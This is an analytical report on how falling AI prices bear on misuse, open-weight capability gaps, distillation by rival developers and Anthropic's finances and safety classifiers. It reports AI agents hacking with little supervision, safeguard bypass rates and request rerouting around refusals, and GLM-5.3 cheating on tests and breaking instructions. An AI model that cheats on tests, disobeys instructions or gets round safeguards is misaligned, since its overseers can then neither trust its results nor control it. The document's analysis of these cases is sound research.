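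The number of AI-related reports rose sharply even without Amazon's. Amazon's AI division made fewer than 31,000 reports of any kind in 2024, so other sources must have made at least 36,000 of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports. In 2025 these other sources made about 400,000, up to 11 times as many. But only about 7,000 of the 400,000 clearly concerned people making or possessing AI-generated abuse images. Another 30,000 concerned people trying to make such images by uploading a file with written instructions, and 133,000 contained no explanation of how anyone had used AI.

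Companies also miss many AI-generated images and videos. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled just over 11,000, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The same statistics can therefore greatly exaggerate the growth in AI-generated images and understate their number. The harm to individual children is clearer. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims from 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

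Cheaper text tokens probably have little effect on the creation of fake nude images. Small image generators run on home computers, where each additional image costs almost nothing. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, require no skill, and victims' classmates often make the images. Controls on the apps and on sharing the images are therefore likely to matter more than the price of AI.

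### When skill is the scarce resource

Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help detect a dangerous strain early or help someone create one. Anthropic does not accuse the researcher of intending harm. The researcher and Claude exchanged thousands of messages. At the list prices of the models involved, 5,000 messages with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would cost less than $100, far less than a secure laboratory.

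The model's capability mattered more. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to two of its weakest models, which the company says gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Neither case shows that AI helped anyone make a weapon, but the researchers in both appear to have had the laboratory training that novices in uplift trials lacked.

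A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided missiles used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, whom it might have struggled to hire. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Lower AI prices would save such a project very little, but a more capable model could bring it closer to success.

Anthropic found AI agents that broke into systems and stole data from several organisations at once, for hours or days, with little supervision. Yet SiliconANGLE reports that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack on a real target by September 2026. The two companies may define autonomy differently, since people still chose the targets in Anthropic's cases and decided how to profit from them. Autonomy is also a poor measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins that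 Anthropic describes.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding the flaw too.

AI systems can also fix software flaws. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software. The seven finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied fixes for 11. By October, Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people checking each one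 before submission.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn such flaws into working attacks and succeeded only twice. At the time, finding a flaw was much cheaper than exploiting it, which favoured defenders who could repair flaws quickly. Newer models are better at exploitation, so this advantage may have shrunk.

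Mozilla has paid security engineers, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and cheap AI can make their work harder. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. In 2025, only about one report in 20 described a real security flaw. But careful use of AI also helped curl. In autumn 2025, one researcher's AI-assisted list of suspected faults led to about 50 fixes.

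Cheaper tokens help maintainers if people spend the savings on testing and repairs, but add to their burden if people spend them on more untested reports. Suppose a scan costs $100 and produces 100 reports, five of them genuine, and a volunteer needs an hour to check each one. If tokens become 90 per cent cheaper, the scan costs $10, but the volunteer still needs 100 hours. If the person running the scan spends the saved $90 on having the AI test its own findings, and this removes 80 of the false reports, the volunteer needs only 20 hours.

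The attackers in Anthropic's cases mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and equipment that nobody had updated. A small organisation such as a clinic can easily find out that its software is out of date, but it may have nobody to install the update. Microsoft (2026) says AI can speed up analysis and response for defenders as well as attackers, but its main recommendations include stronger sign-in checks and tighter limits on what each account can do. There is little direct evidence that cheap AI has made small organisations safer. They may benefit most through their suppliers, because a software company that fixes a flaw through an automatic update protects every customer, including those with no technical staff.

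### Misuse that nobody can see

AI developers can monitor their own services, but nobody routinely sees what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. The Mali surveillance system was discovered only because its programmer used Claude to build it. If he had used a private model for that too, no AI company would have had a record of it.

Developers detect misuse only on the services they monitor, so reported cases could fall while total misuse rises. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in one year, 900 of them on monitored services, and developers detect and report a fifth of those, or 180. The next year there are 2,000 cases, but better open-weight models have drawn most attackers away, leaving only 800 cases on monitored services. At the same detection rate, developers report 160, although misuse has doubled. Better detection can also make reports rise while misuse stays the same.

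Even on monitored services, a developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. One reseller that Anthropic investigated automatically sent biology requests to a more permissive model if Claude would refuse them, so Anthropic's records of the reseller's customers' work were incomplete. Developers also decide which cases to publish, and they have a commercial interest in showing that their safeguards work.

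### What the cases reveal about price

The cases in Anthropic's misuse report ended in August 2026. The company did not cut the list price of its Opus models until September, and its largest cut, to its cheapest model, came later still. Those cuts therefore cannot have caused the misuse. The cases show that attackers could afford AI, or get it for free, before the price war reached Anthropic.

Attackers' choice of model is also hard to attribute to price. In the cases it reports, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Fable cost twice as much as Opus, which may have deterred some attackers, but it also had stronger safeguards. The only group known to have tried Fable and abandoned it, employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu, did so because of those safeguards. They switched to an older Claude model and to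 another American company's model, which they considered less well protected.

The trade in stolen API keys suggests that price matters to some criminals. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their account details to sell to other resellers. Lower official prices should make stolen access less valuable but would not end the trade, because stolen keys also hide an attacker's identity and resellers serve people in countries where Anthropic does not sell.

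OpenAI could test the effect of price more directly by using its own records to compare misuse of GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price fell in July, with misuse of Sol, whose price did not change. If OpenAI used the same detection methods for both models and the number of customers caught misusing Luna rose much faster after the price cut, cheaper tokens would be a likely cause. OpenAI would also have to check whether those customers were new or had switched from another model.

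## How long a frontier lead lasts

Open-weight models have usually taken two to ten months to match the best public closed models, depending on the test. This delay, called the capability gap, is roughly how long a leading developer can control a new ability, because anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's safeguards.

### Measuring the gap in days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The calculation is

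gap = date the open-weight model's parameters became public − date a public closed model first reached its score

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the gap was 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 9 June, so Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December.

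The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. A one-point difference in score can also change the gap by months. For example, if the best closed model scores 330 in June and a new one scores 360 in September, an open-weight model released in October is four months behind if it scores 330, but only one month behind if it scores 331.

These figures cover leads that have already ended. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in December with a score of 368, and the length of its lead will be known only when an open-weight model reaches that score.

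### Why estimates differ

The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (Z.ai outside China), scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Even one model can have several gaps. Zhipu released GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* places it on Artificial Analysis' general index. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests, as did the British institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

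| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

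AISI's short tasks test single skills, whereas its main simulated attack is a chain of 32 steps through a company network. Small differences in reliability matter much more in a long chain. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete all 32 in 72 per cent of attempts, compared with 38 per cent for a model that is right 97 per cent of the time. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly.

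The size of the lead also depends on the type of hacking. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding known flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.

Errors in the scores add more uncertainty. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range eight months before Kimi came out, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which just passes the top, came out three days after Kimi. Taken at face value, the interval allows a gap of anywhere from zero to eight months, although some of the error probably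 affects all the models alike.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

Estimates from different dates show no consistent trend. Epoch AI put the average gap on its general index at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months for two models released in the spring and early summer of 2026. Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range, but it comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

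Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend heavily on which releases are compared. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaks at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and narrows to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Although V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, a trend line that starts at V3 shows open-weight models catching up quickly, while one that starts at R1 shows them slipping back.

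Old tests also stop being useful once most models pass them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the period since 2022 into eras and judges each by the tests that mattered at the time.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can manage tasks

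2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

times as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also finds that open-weight models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would draw level in about 11 months. That is a weak forecast, because catching up with a leader is usually easier than overtaking one.

### Tuning, cheating and private models

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, sometimes by training it on questions very similar to those in the tests. They cannot easily do this when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Closed developers can tune their models too, so the larger gap on private tests suggests either that open-weight developers do more tuning or that the private tests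 measure abilities open-weight models lack.

Measurements of a frontier lead can differ widely, as they do for R1. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release, counting from the launch of OpenAI's o1-preview, whose score it matched. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, which used a different set of tasks, found that open-weight models had not caught up with o1 after 11 months.

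Correct answers can also be misleading if a model cheated to get them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model also violated instructions. A business that wants to leave an agent working overnight would care more about this behavior than about a few extra points. Closed models sometimes cheat too, so it is hard to say how much this changes the gap between open and closed models.

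AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the ability of open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

Unreleased models make the leaders' advantage larger than the gap in public scores, as Raschka acknowledges. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and a competitor releases an equal model two months after that, as soon as it is ready, the leader was five months ahead. Attackers can't use a private model unless someone steals it, so the public gap is still the better guide to misuse, though the private lead matters more in a race to automate AI research.

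### How long until it costs a tenth as much

A second useful measure is the time until people can buy a capability for a tenth of its first price, since a capability can become available without becoming cheap. We can calculate this from AISI's data for one level of hacking skill. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, did about as well on the short tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 at July 2026 prices.

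DeepSeek had cut V4-Pro's price by 75 per cent in May. If the cut applied equally to every kind of token, each task cost about $1.12 at launch, or 9 per cent of what it cost with Opus. The delay was therefore five months, the same as the capability gap.

The saving can shrink again, as it did when DeepSeek raised its prices in August. If all its token prices rose as much as its output price, a task costs about $0.64 off-peak and $1.27 during Beijing's working hours. The higher price is just over a tenth of the original.

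A full run of the long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper than Opus 4.5 and seven months older than V4-Pro. Some open-weight models also offer smaller savings. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks after four months, but it cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17, a saving of only 60 per cent.

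The earlier formula for a follower's delay also gives how long a steadily falling price takes to drop to a tenth of its starting level. That is about 11 months at Roodman's rate of a 13-fold fall per year, and 12 to 17 months at the 5- to 10-fold yearly rates in *The Price of Progress*. Five months is much shorter than either, partly because DeepSeek charges so little and partly because the comparison includes only tasks that V4-Pro never failed.

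People who want to run models without a hosting provider have had to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

### Copying through false accounts

Selling access to a model also gives competitors a chance to copy it. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

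Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, programming, computer vision |
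| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced worked examples for training. It also prompted Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to reward its own model. MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

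Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and details attached to the requests, and that other firms had seen some of the same activity. The announcement includes no replies from the three developers and no records an outsider could check. Anthropic's later misuse report also describes the Zhipu employees who gave up on Fable.

The price of tokens was probably not much of an obstacle. If each exchange used 1,000 input and 2,000 output tokens, all 16 million would have cost about $880,000 at the $5 and $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus until September. Training a model costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take about four million GPU-hours on H100s if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Renting them at late-November prices would cost about $12 million, excluding failed experiments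 and salaries.

September's Opus price cut would have saved the copiers about $176,000. The deepest cuts of 2026 were to small models, which competitors have the least reason to copy. Identity checks could matter more than price cuts. If they raised the cost of a false account to $25, replacing 24,000 accounts would cost $600,000, and the delays might hurt the copiers more than the expense.

### How much copying explains

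Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on copied abilities. It has an interest in a high estimate of how much copying contributes, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that copying makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

The amount of alleged copying does not correspond to model quality. MiniMax had about 85 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but its models do not lead the open-weight rankings. Zhipu, which Anthropic did not accuse in February, released what CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model that June. This evidence is only suggestive, because some copying may have gone undetected and a few well-chosen examples can improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

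GLM-5.3's training records do not settle the matter either. Zhipu says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Copied answers are most useful at that stage, but a developer can also use it to improve a model through its own trial and error.

Access to chips explains some of the gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4 had six months earlier, and its estimated training computation was about 1/86 of Grok 4's. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it is unlikely to be wrong by enough to remove the difference. Better methods, copied answers or both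 could explain this efficiency. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, but it released a model that trails Moonshot's by about three months.

Open-weight developers also learn from one another. They can study a published model, adapt its design or continue training it, although Mozilla found that none of 16 notable releases came with a full account of its training data. Copying Claude's answers probably saves followers some time in the later stages of training, but they still need the engineers, methods and chips to build a model that can learn from those answers. Measuring the time saved would require training the same base model twice, once with the answers and once without, and no developer accused of copying has an incentive to publish that experiment.

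### What Anthropic did with its lead

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave the model to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing instead of selling it openly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic also used its lead commercially, by charging twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus.

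The defenders' head start lasted less than five months. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and, like Anthropic, gave it first to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. But Zhipu planned to release the parameters after only two weeks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude. They were testing a competitor's product, though AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested.

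Software makers would have to fix about 57 flaws a day to get through 10,000 in the 175 days between Anthropic's two announcements. Fixes can also help attackers, because they reveal where the flaw was. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. An adaptation buffer of a few months is therefore of limited use to organisations that update slowly.

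Some critics doubted that restricting Mythos was worthwhile. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap. That was premature, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but GLM-5.3 came out two months later.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an earlier prediction that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. When Lambert first made that prediction, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without obvious disaster. After a wave of critical flaws in widely used software in October, Lambert still largely held the view but was nervous about it. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence against Glasswing, because the programme may have helped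 to prevent one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed flaws after Mythos appeared, which fits with defenders having used the lead time, though other AI tools were also improving.

Another objection is that restricted release lets a private company decide whom to protect. A water company that runs its own unusual software does not benefit from a large supplier's updates, so it gets no help unless the developer chooses it, and it cannot appeal. A developer may also favour its own customers or organisations in its own country. Governments would be more accountable, but their intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep flaws secret and exploit them. Anthropic could answer part of the objection by publishing its criteria and letting an independent body hear appeals. Opening access to everyone would have avoided the need to choose, but it would also have given attackers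 the model at the same time as defenders.

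## Whether price competition weakens a safety-focused developer

A price war could make AI less safe if it weakened an unusually careful developer, either by cutting the income that pays for its research or by pushing it to release models sooner. Anthropic is the natural test case because it says its main purpose is safe AI, businesses pay it more per token than they pay OpenAI, and it published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 before selling shares to the public.

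### The argument for staying at the frontier

In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) quotes Anthropic calling its strategy a "calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

The argument for a safety-focused developer to build frontier models is that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers, and that a company that has fallen behind has less influence over laws and industry standards. Training those models costs billions of dollars, so the developer needs customers, or investors who expect it to have some. If a price war takes that money away, the developer falls behind and loses influence.

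Critics reply that another strong competitor speeds up the race, and in most of the race models described earlier, extra competitors make everyone less careful. Claude Code is a possible example. According to Sacra, Anthropic launched this programming agent in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a similar tool in April and a cloud version in May, though OpenAI might have built both anyway. The bet depends on how fast the frontier would have moved without Anthropic and how much more carefully other developers behave because of it, and nobody can observe either.

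The Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares were due to start trading. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI developed faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell short.

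Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, partly supports the first complaint. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI automate AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing a week later to say it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger extra safety rules.

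Anthropic had already answered this kind of criticism. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In a video for investors, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had to address the risks while having "a viable business at the same time", according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether one company's restraint achieves anything.

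Others dispute the safety label on different grounds. Lansing points out that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. That may be partly because companies write such documents to reassure investors.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

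Bloomberg initially reported that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. The amended S-1 gives $16.956 billion and 15 per cent. The adjusted margin leaves out charitable donations and shares given to staff.

The table combines figures from Rijo, Sacra and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The second-quarter computing cost and all first-quarter results except revenue are calculated from other published totals.

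| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion | about −12% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The much larger net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is a poor measure of the business's performance. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment related to the company's financing. The third-quarter operating loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

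Price competition reduced Anthropic's income. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had bought as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18 per cent instead of 15. The true effect is probably smaller, because lower prices attracted some extra use.

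A shortage of computing capacity hurt Anthropic more than price cuts did. The company attributes its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of capacity that it rented at short notice, at significantly higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If the short-term capacity cost 25 per cent more (an assumed figure), paying the long-term price would have saved $1 billion and raised the margin to about 21 per cent. A surplus that cut short-term rents by a fifth would have saved Anthropic about $1 billion a quarter, more than it lost through price reductions.

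A lasting surplus could hurt Anthropic because it has promised to buy so much capacity. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, with about half due before 2031 and $69.8 billion due in the 12 months to September 2027. Its customers have promised far less, with only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September. Franzen reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from usage-based charges, much of it without long-term commitments, while Anthropic may have to pay suppliers for capacity it doesn't use.

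Suppose Anthropic's revenue over those 12 months is $80 billion, Sacra's estimate of its annual rate in October. After paying the $69.8 billion, it would have $10.2 billion left for everything else. If lower prices cut revenue by a tenth, it would have $2.2 billion left, about a third of its staff costs at the first-half rate. Safety researchers would then have to compete with every other department for money.

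Anthropic has a large financial cushion against price competition. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale could raise another $68.5 billion. The pressure grows later because its spending commitments average roughly $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic can afford that if revenue keeps growing quickly, but the cushion would last only a few years if revenue stops growing.

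Shareholders would find it hard to force cuts to safety work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company that must balance profit against a public purpose. A trust with no financial interest can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Suppliers have more leverage because, as Franzen notes, missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements and cut off its access to essential computing.

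### Why businesses pay more for Claude

Ramp found in September that American businesses were paying Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. OpenAI's average had fallen faster since 1 August, so Anthropic's premium had grown from about 50 to almost 90 per cent, by the figures Roytburg reports. Kharazian nevertheless thinks Anthropic's pricing power is weakening, because OpenAI's lower prices are winning it a growing share of tokens.

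Some of the difference probably comes from what customers buy. If both companies charged the same prices, say $2 per million tokens for a large model and 20 cents for a small one, a company with 39 per cent of its tokens coming from the large model would average 90 cents, and one with 16 per cent would average 48 cents. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had identical list prices, and Anthropic's cheapest model cost less than GPT-5.6 Luna. In the middle of the range, Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-6 Sol, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost the same as Sol.

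Quality is another likely reason. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, Rolfes (2026) argued in July that customers should judge a model by the value of each token, and that the models with the most expensive tokens completed work at the lowest total cost. Anthropic's advantage was less clear by the autumn, when Claude Opus 5.5 cost more to run through Artificial Analysis' tests than GPT-6 Astra, even though Opus had the lower token price. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, customers respond to quality fairly quickly.

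Habit may slow customers from switching developers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their software processes that replacing the model is not enough to dislodge it. It estimates that a lead on tests loses half its value within six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer. But some large customers can move quickly. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. Forkast reports that the programming company Cognition moved its Claude Opus 5 traffic to Fable 5.1 on the day of its release.

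Customers show little sign of paying extra for safety itself. A bank may well pay for an agent that doesn't leak data or exceed its instructions, but the bank would see that as part of the product's quality. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a model from helping someone cause a pandemic, because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. Anthropic advertises that Claude will stay free of ads, which may earn trust without making the model any less dangerous.

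The premium therefore probably reflects both more expensive models and better quality, and habit probably slows its decline. Anthropic can keep the premium only by staying ahead of rivals on quality, which gives even a careful company a reason to release models quickly.

### Pressure from open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what Anthropic can charge customers who don't need the best model. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Sacra reports that American hosts now offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 on US servers and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one common objection to a Chinese model.

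Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic lists commoditisation as a risk in its prospectus, meaning that customers may come to see competing models as interchangeable. The seller of a cheaper model may not need to make money from it. Rolfes says in an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia could offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell chips.

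Amodei told the US Senate in 2023 that open models were going down a very dangerous path as they grew larger. In a 2025 interview, he called openness a red herring in commercial competition, because competition depends on how good a model is and somebody still has to pay to run it. The positions are compatible, since a model can be dangerous without being a serious competitor. But Anthropic also has a financial interest in the safety argument, because other hosts could sell Claude at close to cost if Anthropic published its parameters.

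Restricting access can protect safety and prices. Forkast describes Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic sells only to approved customers, as effectively insulated from open-weight competition. Price competition on ordinary models could therefore encourage a developer to reserve dangerous abilities for approved customers, who may pay more. The advantage lasts only until an open-weight model matches those abilities, which has usually taken months.

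### What safeguards cost

Extra checks on a model's inputs and outputs take computing power. Suppose a million tokens sell for $1 and cost 60 cents to compute. The share of the margin that the checks use up is

o × c ÷ (p − c)

where p is the price, c is the computing cost and o is the extra computing as a fraction of that cost. Checks that add 24 per cent cost 14.4 cents, or 36 per cent of the 40-cent margin. Checks that add 1 per cent cost 0.6 cents, or 1.5 per cent of the margin.

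If competition lowers the price while the computing cost stays at 60 cents, the same checks take more of what is left:

| Price per million tokens | Margin before checks | Taken by checks that add 24% | Taken by checks that add 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 40 cents | 36% | 1.5% |
| $0.80 | 20 cents | 72% | 3% |
| $0.70 | 10 cents | 144% | 6% |

Falling token prices make safeguards harder to afford only when margins shrink too. If the price drops from $1 to 70 cents while computing still costs 60 cents, the more expensive checks turn a profit into a loss. But if better software halves both the price and the computing cost, to 50 and 30 cents, the more expensive checks still take 36 per cent of the margin and the cheaper ones 1.5 per cent.

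These two overheads are close to those Anthropic has published for its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous material such as help with chemical or biological weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that the first practical version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent in an automated test. It added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic described a new version that adds only about 1 per cent to the computing needed. It screens every exchange with a check that uses little computing and sends only suspicious ones to a check that uses more.

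The saving is large at Anthropic's size. If all of its third-quarter computing had gone to serving customers, an extra 24 per cent would have cost $2.4 billion, nearly all of its adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, while an extra 1 per cent would have cost about $100 million.

A safety classifier's mistaken refusals can cost more than the computing it uses, especially for agents. If a task takes 200 requests and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.38 per cent of them at random, more than half of all tasks will hit at least one refusal. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for the new version of its classifier, which would reduce the share of affected tasks to about 10 per cent. Better safeguards can therefore improve a product as well as reduce misuse.

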